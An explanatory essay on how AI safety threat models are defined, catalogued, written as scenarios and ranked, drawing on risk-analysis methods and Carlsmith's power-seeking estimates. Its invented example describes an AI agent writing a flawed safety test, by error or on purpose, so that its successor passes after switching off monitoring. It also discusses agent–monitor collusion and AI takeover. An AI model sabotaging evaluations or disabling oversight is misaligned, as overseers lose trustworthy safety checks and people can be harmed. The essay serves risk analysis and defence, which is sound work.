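# Using Threat Models to Design, Compare and Extend AI Safety Work: How Failure Scenarios Are Prioritized

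## What a threat model is and what lists of them are used for

In AI safety, a threat model is an account of how a class of harm from AI systems could come about, and the assumptions behind that account. For example, a threat model might describe criminals using a chatbot to write malware, or a company losing control of an AI system that runs its research. Researchers, AI companies and regulators list and rank threat models to decide what safety work to do. The practice borrows its methods and vocabulary mainly from computer security and the safety engineering of systems such as reactors and aircraft. People in AI use this vocabulary loosely, so the terms need defining first.

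### The basic terms

A hazard is a source of possible harm, and a harm is the bad outcome itself. An AI model that can find flaws in hospital software is a hazard. A scenario is a sequence of steps that leads from the hazard to the harm. For example, a criminal gang gets access to the model, bypasses its refusals, breaks into a hospital's network and shuts down the intensive care unit, and patients die. A hazard can exist without causing harm, which is why Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, object to the habit of reporting capability scores as if they measured risk. A capability test measures the hazard, but not who would use the model, against which target or by what route.

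A threat model is broader than a scenario. It covers the whole class of attacks like the one on the hospital, and it includes what must be true for them to work, for instance that the gang could not have found the flaws without the AI model. If that assumption is false, the AI model adds little to the danger in any scenario of that class.

A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent a scenario or limit its harm, and a failure mode is a condition under which a safety technique may fail to protect. For example, a model trained to refuse dangerous requests may still comply if a user splits a request into harmless-looking pieces. Engineers use "failure mode" more broadly, for the way in which any failure of a system shows itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that failure modes alone do not establish an existential threat and that the end point must be named. Human extinction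 means that no member of the species is left. Irreversible collapse means that people may survive but have permanently lost the capacity to restore a viable civilization. A pathway to severe disruption needs further steps before it becomes a pathway to either outcome.

A catalogue is a maintained collection of scenarios or risks, each with its own written entry. A taxonomy is a set of categories for sorting them, and one catalogue can use several taxonomies. Taxonomies differ in what they sort by. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* sorts reported AI incidents by 13 kinds of harm, each with five severity levels from negligible to catastrophic. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes each risk by seven attributes, including intent, reach, and whether a human or an AI system acts.

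For "risk" itself, Touzet and colleagues draw on Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, two risk analysts who in 1981 defined it as a set of triplets. Each triplet answers three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what follows if it does? In symbols,

R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩}, i = 1, …, N

where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ its consequences. For the hospital attack, s is the chain of steps above, p might be the chance of it in a given year, and x the number of deaths. The same gang attacking a power company would make another triplet.

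Touzet and colleagues divide the analyst's work along the same lines. Scenario building supplies the s, using fault trees and similar engineering methods, and risk estimation supplies the p and the x. They think neither is much use alone, because an analyst who only estimates will miss whole pathways, and scenarios without estimates give no basis for trade-offs. The definition also explains why a long list is useful. If risk is a set of these triplets, omitting a scenario leaves its risk out of the total, however carefully the analyst estimated the rest. Most lists of AI risks, though, give only the scenario, and often only part of it.

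### From attackers to the system itself

Threat modelling comes from computer security, where the analyst assumes an attacker and the software is the thing to defend. STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised at Microsoft in 1999, is a checklist of six things an attacker may try: spoofing an identity, tampering with data, repudiating an action (denying having done it), disclosing information, denying service, and elevating privileges. A developer goes through a design part by part and asks which of the six apply. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, publishes ATT&CK, a catalogue of what real intruders have done. It lists their tactics (the goal at each stage of an intrusion) and the techniques they used for each tactic. MITRE's ATLAS does the same for attacks on AI systems, such as poisoning a model's training data.

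Touzet and colleagues keep close to that usage, treating threat modelling as the branch of risk modelling in which an adversary usually intends the harm, as with cybercriminals or terrorists. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want, use the term more broadly because they worry that the system itself may be the source of harm, with no outsider involved. *Solving the Right Problem*, a joint project of the Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute to review and catalogue existing threat models, defines one as a description of the causal mechanisms and pathways by which AI could lead to an existential catastrophe. Such a pathway may include an attacker, but the definition doesn't require one.

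In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, argues that this borrowing leads people to the wrong tools. Security protects a system from its surroundings, Khlaaf writes, while safety protects the surroundings from the system. A security threat model of a medical chatbot would show how someone might steal it or corrupt its training data, but not that the chatbot, even without an attack, gives dangerous advice to people with a rare condition. For harms that a model itself poses, Khlaaf recommends building on system safety frameworks such as MIL-STD-882E, the US military's standard. Khlaaf also distinguishes safety from alignment. Doing what the designers intended is a requirement like any other specification, and a system can meet it and still hurt people, because what the designers intended may itself be harmful.

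The distinction is sound, and for most AI products in use it determines which analysis to run. It is harder to apply to a capable system that works against its overseers. A model that behaves well only while it detects a test is a source of harm, which is a concern for safety analysis. It is also an intelligent opponent of its safeguards, which security specialists have always planned for. Such a model therefore calls for both kinds of analysis. Khlaaf leaves some room for this, noting that threats can count as a type of hazard when an assessment combines security with safety.

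### How the AI is built and how it does harm

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, splits a threat model into two parts in the undated slides *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*. The development model is an account of how people come to build AGI (artificial general intelligence), and the risk model is an account of how that AGI leads to existential catastrophe. Shah uses "AGI" for any powerful AI system and deliberately leaves the level of power vague. The slides include examples of what goes wrong when either model is missing.

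In one familiar story, a utility maximizer picks whichever plan scores highest on some numerical goal. Power, resources and its own survival help with almost any goal, so the system seeks them at people's expense. This is a risk model, and it suggests remedies such as building systems that maximize less hard, penalizing large side effects, or having the system learn the right goal from human behaviour. But the story contains no development model, and Shah gives no estimate of how likely real AGI is to fit the description.

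One can also start from how AGI might be developed. Shah finds it plausible that AGI could grow out of language models, or out of deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from rewards. But neither route includes an account of what goes wrong, so there is no specific problem for a solution to address.

Shah's own threat model has both parts. Neural networks that train on many different tasks develop general skills. When the world changes, as in a pandemic, such a network uses its general reasoning to adapt. It still has a large effect on the world but no longer does what people want. This model suggests several things to work on: training on the right objective, inspecting the network to check that it learned the right concepts, searching for inputs on which it generalizes badly, choosing data and architectures that favour good generalization, and having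 the network fall back on a safe default policy in unfamiliar situations.

Shah adds that both halves of the model, development and risk, must use the same definition of AGI. Otherwise an analyst can show that one kind of system would be dangerous and that a different kind is likely, then combine the two into a conclusion that neither supports. At the time, Shah thought the field had no compelling examples of such models. Leading companies now build their systems with neural networks, a route Shah called debatable but more likely than not. This has made the development half easier to defend, and the dispute is now about the risk half.

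Paul Christiano's definition of the term fits less well with lists. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, according to Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*. Another researcher once asked him which compelling threat models still lacked a good public write-up, and he replied that a threat model is a model of the whole space of threats, a way of dividing it up that everyone can make for themselves, and not a short list of things that someone might discover. Others in the discussion used the phrase for a single part of that divided space. In security, one such part is attackers who know one or two unpatched flaws, want to steal information, and have a helper inside the company without administrator rights. Many different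 gangs fit that description, and a defence against such attackers works on all of them.

A catalogue needs "threat model" to mean a piece of the space, because each piece can have its own entry. Christiano's sense is still a useful warning that people can divide the same space in many ways. Two catalogues with almost no entries in common may both be sound, and a long list may still leave part of the space uncovered. Christiano also said that so few people write detailed scenarios because it takes a lot of work and anything concrete is almost certainly wrong.

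### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The largest attempt to collect AI risks in one place is a public database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It began with 777 risks from 43 published taxonomies (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, *The AI Risk Repository*, 2024) and had grown to 1,612 risks from 65 taxonomies by April 2025. Version 4, which the MIT AI Risk Initiative announced that December in its *Repository Update* (2025), added nine more taxonomies. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in which experts ranked the repository's categories, gives the total as 1,725 risks from 74 taxonomies.

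Slattery and colleagues searched academic databases, screened the results using rules they had set in advance, asked the included documents' authors what was missing, and followed citations backwards and forwards. They copied each risk into a spreadsheet with a quotation and page number, and coded it as its source presented it. To build the categories, they started with the existing classification that fitted best, tried to sort every risk into it, changed it where risks did not fit, and repeated this until every risk fitted. They produced two taxonomies because some sources classify causes and others classify hazards and harms, and they could not merge the two.

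The causal taxonomy records who or what causes each risk, whether it is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. In the 1,612-risk version, sources attributed 41% of risks to AI systems and 39% to humans, with the rest unclear or due to something else. They described 34% of risks as intentional and 35% as unintentional. About 62% arose after deployment and 13% before. A catalogue that assumed a human attacker, as the security tools do, would leave out many of these risks.

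The domain taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains. The percentages below come from the same version. The third column gives each domain's share of all risks in the database, and the last column gives the share of source documents that mention the domain.

| Domain | Subdomains | Risks | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation; exposure to toxic content; unequal performance across groups | 15% | 70% |
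| 2. Privacy and security | Compromise of privacy; security vulnerabilities and attacks | 12% | 68% |
| 3. Misinformation | False or misleading information; pollution of the information ecosystem | 4% | 46% |
| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 16% | 71% |
| 5. Human–computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency and autonomy | 7% | 49% |
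| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Power centralization; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm | 19% | 76% |
| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals against human ones; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks | 26% | 75% |

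No source document covered all 24 subdomains. The most comprehensive covered 19 and the average was 8, which is the strongest argument for merging the documents. But the percentages measure what people have written about and depend on how finely each writer divides the risks, so they don't rank the risks by danger. For example, multi-agent risks, which arise when several AI systems interact, make up 3% of the database, or roughly fifty entries, but those entries come from only about three documents (5%).

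The categories also change. In December 2024, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024) counted 23 subdomains, and the next version added multi-agent risks. On its web page *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, subdomain 4.2 is fraud and 4.3 is cyberattacks and weapons, but the paper reverses them, so citing a subdomain by number alone may send readers to the wrong one.

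A bigger limitation is that most of these categories are not threat models, because they don't give the steps that lead from a hazard to a harm. "Dangerous capabilities" is a hazard, "unfair discrimination" is a harm, and "governance failure" is closer to a missing safeguard. Khlaaf had already complained in 2023 that collections of every possible harm leave out how a harm applies to a particular system and how probable it is. A newer catalogue is meant to supply the steps for the worst outcomes. According to a Russian-language news report of November 2026, *95 сценариев катастрофы из-за ИИ* ("95 scenarios of AI catastrophe"), researchers including Peter Slattery went through 3,184 documents, kept 58, and drew from them 95 scenarios that end in extinction, irreversible collapse or total dystopia. They sorted the scenarios into eight families and wrote out a sequence of events for each family,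 so that experts can judge the steps one at a time. They too warn that the number of scenarios in a family does not indicate its probability.

Developers and regulators use lists like these to design safety measures, choosing safeguards that would interrupt the listed scenarios. Researchers use them to compare safety proposals, checking each against the same failure modes to see which it doesn't address. Someone who notices a new danger can check whether it is already listed and, if it isn't, extend the list with a new entry.

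## How a scenario is written so that it can be compared and tested

A catalogue entry can be as short as "AI systems may undermine their own oversight". A researcher can categorize that entry, but can't tell which safeguard would help or what evidence would count against it. According to Touzet and colleagues, a well-formed scenario includes the hazard that starts it, the conditions that must already hold, the events in causal order (including what people do), the points where existing safeguards may work or fail, and the final harm. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) also calls for discrete, measurable steps and a record of the methods and experts behind each scenario.

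An entry in a shared catalogue needs a few more parts, because strangers will cite it, dispute it and compare it with other entries. The invented example below has all of these parts.

### One entry, written out

A company asks its AI research agent to write a safety test for the agent's successor, the company's next model. In the test, the successor works in a simulated office network, and a script counts how often the successor switches off monitoring software that gets in its way. The script reads these violations from a log, and counts zero if a run has no log. But switching off the monitoring also stops the log, so the runs with the worst behaviour get perfect scores. Nobody notices, and the company releases the successor.

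| Step | Assumption | Warning sign | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent writes a script that counts a missing log as zero violations | Capability: the agent codes well enough that the company relies on it | Engineers find similar errors in the agent's other scripts | Staff write the scripts that grade safety tests |
| 2. A reviewer approves the script | Human behaviour: the reviewer doesn't try it on a run without a log | Reviewers approve more code in less time | Plant a known violation, delete its log, and see if the script counts it |
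| 3. The successor switches off monitoring during the test and passes | Capability: the successor already behaves this way in tests | There are fewer logs than runs | Reject any result with a missing log |
| 4. The company releases the successor | Human behaviour: managers rely on this one test | Other tests give worse scores | Require a second test by a separate team |
| 5. A hospital uses the successor to maintain its alarm software | Deployment: customers let it stop running programs | Customers report programs that stop without explanation | Deny it permission to stop alarms |
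| 6. The successor switches off an alarm that interrupts an update, and patients die | Human behaviour: nurses trust the alarm and don't notice its silence | Staff at other hospitals find silent alarms in time | Install a backup alarm that the successor can't reach |

The identifier is FST-1, for "flawed successor test". It should stay the same when editors rearrange the catalogue, or readers will find the wrong entry, as can happen with the MIT repository's subdomain numbers. The starting condition is that a company lets an AI agent write safety tests for later models. The harm is patient deaths, which readers can count and compare with the harm in other entries.

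The table labels each assumption by kind because different people can check different kinds. An engineer can measure what the agent can do, and the company's contracts show what permissions its customers grant. Finding out how closely reviewers read is harder and probably takes an experiment.

The evidence is better for some steps than for others. For the early steps, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) is a good source. It uses public documents to reconstruct how a typical leading AI company supervises its internal coding agents. These agents can read the code of their own safeguards and could technically try to change it. An AI reviewer screens the agents' code, and staff then review it before it is merged into the shared codebase. But the AI reviewer covers research code less consistently, and a safety test may well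 be research code. The human reviewer sees the agent's explanation before or alongside the code, which Carlucci and colleagues expect to sway even a careful reader. Separate monitoring of the agent happens after its session ends, so a warning may arrive too late to stop the merge. The reconstruction is not based on observing a company at work. It is evidence that an agent has the opportunity to get a flaw past review, but not of how often reviewers miss one. The hospital steps are invented, and the entry should label them that way.

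Finally, FST-1 should link to entries that share steps with it. One such entry might describe managers who see a failed test and release the model anyway. The hospital steps would be the same, so a backup alarm would be a safeguard in both scenarios.

### Honest error and intent

In the scenario so far, the agent wrote the line of code by mistake. If it wrote the same line on purpose, to get its successor released, the script, the release and the deaths would be identical, but much of the rest would change. The entry therefore has to split into FST-1a (error) and FST-1b (intent).

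FST-1b requires the extra assumptions that the agent has a goal the release would serve, understands what the script is for, and can predict what reviewers will overlook. Each assumption needs its own evidence. The warning signs differ too. A careless agent leaves flaws throughout its work, and some will make the successor look worse than it is, whereas deliberate flaws would cluster in safety tests and all favour the successor.

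A second copy of the agent can reasonably check for honest mistakes, though it may share the first copy's blind spots. It is a poor check against sabotage because it may also share the first copy's goal. AI companies already recognise collusion between an agent and the AI that monitors it as a risk, according to the documents that Carlucci and colleagues collected. Engineers can respond to an honest error by fixing the script and running the test again, but after sabotage they can't trust anything else that the agent wrote.

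The split also matters when someone later estimates the probability of each step. Whether the reviewer misses the flaw depends partly on luck in FST-1a, but in FST-1b the agent picks the flaw because the reviewer will miss it, so steps 1 and 2 are not independent. Touzet and colleagues describe the same problem with phishing emails. Attackers whose first 100 attempts fail apply what they learned to the 101st, so an analyst who treats the attempts as independent will underestimate the risk of a break-in.

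In at least one more version of the scenario, an employee tells the agent to rig the test. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) notes that people may help to bring about an intentional loss of control. Safeguards for this version would have to include checks on staff, and the catalogue would need an entry for it, FST-1c.

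### The same example built with four methods

Someone who starts with a story, as above, records only the route to harm that they thought of. Safety engineers have systematic ways to find other routes. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) combines working forwards from a source of risk, such as a model's capabilities, with working backwards from a harm to whatever made it possible.

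**Fault tree.** The analyst starts from the harm and asks what must have happened, joining the answers with AND and OR. For the patients to die, the company must release an unsafe successor AND the hospital must give it access to the alarms AND nobody must notice the silence in time. The release breaks down further:

Unsafe release = U AND [(F AND R AND (N OR S)) OR I]

U means the successor switches off monitoring, F that the script has the flaw, and R that the reviewer misses it. N means there is no second test, S that the second test reuses the same script, and I that managers ignore a bad result. The smallest combinations that cause the release, which engineers call minimal cut sets, are {U, F, R, N}, {U, F, R, S} and {U, I}. An independent second test that works would block the first two combinations but not {U, I}, which needs only two things to go wrong. {U, I} isn't in the original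 story and was found by working backwards.

A fault tree has a box for "the reviewer misses the flaw" but no natural place for the growing volume of code that makes reviewers hurry. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, object to backward chaining for this reason. They argue that analysts searching for the root cause leave out feedback loops and diffuse causes such as pressure to be productive. The tree also doesn't show the link between F and R when the agent chooses a flaw that the reviewer will miss.

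In an **event tree**, the analyst starts from one event, here the flawed script, and asks a series of yes-or-no questions about what happens next. If the reviewer catches the flaw, an engineer fixes the script. If the reviewer misses it but a second test reveals it, the release is late. If the test also misses it but a trial with a few customers reveals it, the company withdraws the model after some outages. If the trial misses it too, the hospital's backup alarm either works, and the staff have a near miss, or fails, and patients die. These four questions give five endings, and the milder ones are useful to someone looking for warning signs.

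But an event tree contains only what follows from its starting event. The managers who ignore a bad result don't appear in the tree, because in their case the script works. Carlucci and colleagues set aside both kinds of tree for loss of control, arguing that they trace accidents to failed parts and assume an identifiable trigger. A gradual loss of control may not have such a trigger. Nuclear and aviation engineers do use the two kinds of tree together. A bow-tie diagram joins them, with causes to the left of a critical event and consequences to the right.

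**Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA).** The analyst lists the parts of the system and asks how each could fail:

| Part | How it may fail | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Grading script | Counts a missing log as zero violations | The score is too good when logs are missing |
| Log | Stops when monitoring stops | Some actions leave no record |
| Reviewer | Relies on the agent's explanation | Flaws stay in the script |
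| Release managers | See only the final score | Nobody asks how many logs are missing |

This method is thorough and turns up dull but important items, such as managers who see only one number. But an analyst who goes row by row could rate the failures in the top two rows as minor, since logs go missing for many harmless reasons and many programmers would let a missing log count as zero. Together the two failures are dangerous, because logs go missing in exactly the runs that matter. Carlucci and colleagues rejected FMEA because it can miss such combinations.

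In **Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)**, the analyst draws a diagram of who controls what, showing the commands that go down and the feedback that comes back up. Each command can be unsafe in four ways: someone fails to give it, gives it when they shouldn't, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or too late. In the example, managers control the release, their command is "approve", and their feedback is the test score. Approval is unsafe if the successor still switches off monitoring. The managers would approve anyway because the score is wrong, and it is wrong because the agent wrote the script that produces it. This can happen without anything breaking, since the script runs as written and the reviewer may have followed every rule. Barrett and colleagues treat this as a central reason to use STPA for AI, because each AI system may operate exactly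 as trained and still create a hazard.

Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to an internal coding agent, and one of their eight hazards, H-7, is close to FST-1. In H-7, safety criteria, monitoring tools or training data "are influenced by the system being evaluated". They turn this hazard into three constraints. The company must keep its tests independent of the system under test (SC-7a). If the system has influenced a test anyway, the company must detect this and set the test aside until it can rebuild it from independent sources (SC-7b). If the company has already relied on the test and suffered losses, it must find every assessment that used it, discard the conclusions, evaluate the system again and correct the decisions (SC-7c). In FST-1, however, the system under test is the successor and its predecessor wrote the test, so a company could obey SC-7a and still have this accident. The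 constraint should therefore cover related models too.

The hazards an analyst finds with STPA depend on how they draw the control structure. The structure in that study has three controllers (a safety team, a software engineer and the agent) and seven commands, such as stopping the agent or writing code. None of the seven covers testing or releasing a model, and only one unsafe command in the study, the agent writing harmful code, traces back to H-7. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts would draw other structures and find other hazards. The output is also hard to handle, since a language model generated about 250 candidate scenarios and a second instance had to group them into 35 types. Barrett and colleagues have so far worked out only a simple control loop, and they list AI systems that modify their own training among the cases they have yet to work out.

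For the slowest version of the example, Carlucci and colleagues add the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which traces how ordinary variation in daily work adds up. The agent's code enters the shared codebase, the agent reads that codebase as context for its next task, and over months the company's tests come to reflect the agent's judgement. A test can then miss a problem even though no single line of it is faulty. But FRAM assumes that everyone is doing their best, so it suits FST-1a and not FST-1b.

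For an entry like this one, STPA is probably the best method to start with, because it shows the loop in which one model writes the test for the next. A fault tree of the release decision can follow, since analysts can later assign a probability to each of its events.

### Published formats

Published formats for AI scenarios leave out different parts of the entry above, mostly because their makers wanted them for different jobs.

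*Threat Model Literature Review*, written by alignment researchers at DeepMind in 2022, covers published accounts of how misaligned AI could cause an existential catastrophe. It sorts them by the technical cause of the misalignment and by the path to catastrophe. One cause is specification gaming, in which a system exploits a faulty reward. Another is goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but not in new situations. The most common path is misaligned power-seeking. Each write-up summarizes an account and gives its strengths and weaknesses, and some separate the development model from the risk model, as Shah recommends. FST-1b would fit under power-seeking if the agent rigs the test to gain influence. FST-1a has no obvious place, because the agent's mistake doesn't come from a misaligned goal. The focus on misalignment is fair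 for a review meant to help choose alignment projects, but it makes the scheme too narrow for a general catalogue. Not everyone in alignment accepted the scheme either. *Cheat sheet of AI X-risk*, a document to which anyone can suggest edits, began as a correction to the review's account of technical causes.

The X-Risk Sheets that Hendrycks and Mazeika published the same year are forms that researchers fill in about their own papers. Eight of the 15 questions are about the work's long-term effect on advanced AI, six are about whether it advances safety more than general capabilities, and one is for anything else. In a single answer, the researcher describes a future scenario in which the work could prevent a sudden, large loss of life. Someone who had invented a better way to review grading scripts could cite FST-1 there. They would also have to tick a box if the approach depends strongly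 on human reliability, which is a relevant question about the reviewer in step 2. The form has separate questions for direct effects and for diffuse ones, such as a better safety culture, so that useful work doesn't need a simple causal story. But two sheets with different scenarios have nothing in common to compare, because the form has no questions about steps or assumptions.

The 2025 format in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* makes comparison easier by giving each risk a short pathway, from hazard to event to consequence, and a code for each of seven dimensions. For cyberattacks, the hazard is a model with offensive skills, the event is an attack, and the consequence might be damage to critical infrastructure. FST-1a and FST-1b would differ in intent and in competency, which records whether a model fails at something people want or succeeds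 at something they don't. The safeguards suggested for each code fit less well. Those for intentional risks include identity checks on customers and action against malicious users, which do nothing about an agent inside the company. The suggestions for risks in which an AI system acts, such as making agents' activity more visible, fit better.

Assigning the codes also takes a good deal of judgement. Chin codes the effects of biological weapons as "internalized", meaning that they are mostly confined to those involved in the activity, although most victims of an epidemic would be bystanders. The intent for sudden loss of control is coded as "variable", which does not distinguish error from intent. The event in that pathway, an AI system making bioweapons and building drones, comes from a work of fiction. Chin acknowledges that each pathway is only one of many and assigns no probabilities.

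One format, borrowed from computer security, starts from the assets an attacker might want to reach. In *Threat Modeling for AI*, Intel researchers Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025) list eight types of asset in an AI system, including its training data, the model's parameters, and the criteria and results of its validation. For each asset, they ask which of nine capabilities an attacker could gain. Four are ways to read the asset, four are ways to alter it, and one is the ability to withhold it. A capability over one asset can also give an attacker capabilities over another. For example, someone who can change anything in the validation criteria can influence the results, and through them later decisions about the model.

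Applied to FST-1b, this analysis shows that the agent has full power to rewrite the validation criteria, and the obvious remedy is to let it read the grading script but not change it. The analysis can also be reused. An attack-by-attack method makes defenders go through the whole product again for each new attack, whereas Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues have them work out once how each weakness could affect each asset, and then look up which attacks that permits. But their method assumes an adversary, the same limit Khlaaf pointed out in security tools, so it would miss the honest mistake in FST-1a. Validation criteria, the asset that matters most for FST-1, are also the least developed in the paper. The examples given for them repeat the list for user inputs, apparently by accident.

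### Why detail misleads, and why to keep it

A fully written entry like FST-1 has a drawback. Each detail makes the story easier to picture, and each makes it less probable, because two things can't be more likely to happen together than either is alone:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

People often judge a detailed story to be more likely than one of its parts, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. If each of the six steps in FST-1 had an 80% chance given the steps before it, the whole story would have about a 26% chance (0.8⁶). A reader who finds every step plausible could easily guess a much higher number.

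Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, suggests reducing each story to a small set of assumptions. In Nanda's breakdown, the classic story of an AI system that seizes power assumes that the system outperforms the best people at some important tasks, makes and carries out plans, understands what power over people would do for it, and has some incentive to seek that power against their wishes. Researchers can then check a given system against the list. GPT-3, an early language model, didn't worry Nanda much, despite its other abilities, because it was not a planner. Each assumption also suggests a safeguard, such as building a system that is good only at science and knows little about people.

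FST-1 reduces to five assumptions:

1. AI agents write or edit tests that companies use to decide whether a later model is safe.
2. A flaw in such a test can survive every check before release.
3. The later model has the dangerous tendency that the test should detect.
4. The company relies on the test.
5. Nothing after the release prevents serious harm.

In FST-1b, the agent is also trying to get the later model released and can predict what reviewers will miss. The list leaves out the logs and the hospital, so it covers many other flaws and customers and is more probable than the story. Reviewers can also dispute it one line at a time.

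A list of assumptions can mislead in the opposite direction, by making a scenario seem less likely than it is. The DeepMind review describes a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who broke the power-seeking argument into six claims and estimated a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith then raised the figure by a couple of percentage points, because a catastrophe could happen in a way that violates one of the six claims. The reviewers also worried that multiplying a chain of claims makes the final estimate too low, since people seldom give any claim a probability close to 100% even when they should.

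They also saw both advantages and drawbacks in detail. Ajeya Cotra's scenario follows a single model named Alex through training and deployment. They thought the specific training method might not matter, since any method that produces a competent, creative planner would pose a similar threat. But they found one of Paul Christiano's scenarios hard to judge because it was too vague about which systems people had automated and how those systems went wrong. They praised Richard Ngo for describing a particular kind of deep learning system, because experimenters could work with it, but noted that the specifics might go out of date.

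Nanda, too, wants to keep concrete stories. Research on a technology that doesn't exist yet tends to lack direction, and a specific story can provide it even if the story is wrong in many ways. A story also gives researchers something to test. A company can give 20 reviewers a script that counts missing logs as zero and see how many object, but nobody can run an experiment on a claim as general as "a flaw in such a test can survive every check". It is probably best to put the assumptions at the top of the entry and the story underneath, labelled as an example, with room for more. If a company then fixes its handling of missing logs, it has dealt with only one example, and all five assumptions may still be true.

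## Rules for deciding which scenarios come first

No safety team can work on every entry in a catalogue at once, so someone has to put the entries in order. The usual rule is to rank them by expected harm, which is the probability of each outcome multiplied by its size and summed over outcomes. In the notation of Kaplan and Garrick's triplets,

expected harm = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

Here are three scenarios with invented numbers. Scenario C is the flawed successor test (FST-1), in which an AI agent's faulty script lets an unsafe model pass.

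| Scenario | Chance per year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Terrorists use an AI model to make a pathogen | 0.5% | 1,000,000 | 5,000 |
| B. Criminals use AI models to shut down hospital networks | 40% | 500 | 200 |
| C. The flawed successor test | 10% | 200 | 20 |

B is 80 times more likely than A, but A would kill 2,000 times as many people, so A's expected harm is 25 times larger. Ranking A first is right for someone who wants to save as many lives as possible if the numbers are correct and both scenarios are equally easy to prevent, but usually neither condition holds.

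### Multiplying the steps

Nobody can check the 0.5% by counting past pandemics that terrorists made with AI. An analyst can instead break the scenario into steps and multiply:

P(scenario) = P(E₁) × P(E₂ | E₁) × P(E₃ | E₁, E₂) × …

The vertical bar means "given that", so each probability is conditional on all the earlier steps having happened. People often forget this. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the agent in scenario C puts a flaw in the script, and reviewers miss 10% of ordinary flaws. Multiplying these gives a 2% chance that the agent adds a flaw and reviewers miss it. But if the agent chooses flaws that reviewers tend to miss, and they miss 80% of those, the chance is 16%.

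In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith used this method to estimate the chance that AI systems permanently take power from humanity by 2070. The six premises concern systems with the skill, planning and understanding of power in Nanda's breakdown. In 2023, superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events) gave their own estimates for the same premises, and Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

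| Premise, given the ones before it | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
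| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | about 5% | about 0.2% |

Carlsmith called the 5% a lower bound, since some routes to catastrophe bypass a premise. For example, someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity even without a strong incentive to. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the estimate to over 10% without restating the probabilities of the six premises. In late 2025, Carlsmith wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the technology has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's future. That estimate has no end date and doesn't depend on the six premises, so it isn't strictly an update of the 5%.

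The original estimate was also very uncertain. The product ranged from about 1% to 40% with low and high values for the premises, and Carlsmith's central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. An estimate this uncertain is precise enough to distinguish this scenario from one a thousand times less harmful, but not from one half as harmful.

To check for the downward bias that worried the DeepMind reviewers, Carlsmith compressed the argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. Carlsmith acknowledges that this is a weak check, because someone who has spent a long time with the six premises will tend to choose three numbers that agree with them. The superforecasters' answers are a better check. They put the probability of all six premises together at 1%, five times the product of their separate answers. Part of the gap may be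 a statistical artefact, since the product of several medians needn't equal the median of the products.

The breakdown is more useful for locating disagreements. The two sets of numbers differ most on premise 5, by a factor of eight, so evidence about whether a trillion-dollar failure would keep growing could do more to settle the dispute than evidence about when the technology arrives. Other critics object to earlier premises. According to *Threat Model Literature Review*, the argument's key hypothesis is that a system with faulty goals will seek power by default. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that none of the leading defences of this hypothesis establishes it in a strong enough form to support the argument. A reader who agrees with Thorstad should lower the probability of premise 3 or 4, and halving either one halves the total.

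### Adding the routes

A product covers only one way for things to go wrong. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, complained that most discussion assumed a single story, in which a research group builds a superintelligent AI that escapes and takes over the world. Critics could fairly say that such a specific story was unlikely. Sotala replied that there are many stories, of the form "A or B or C", and that any one of them would be enough. (This was three years before Carlsmith's report, so it isn't a response to it, but the point applies.)

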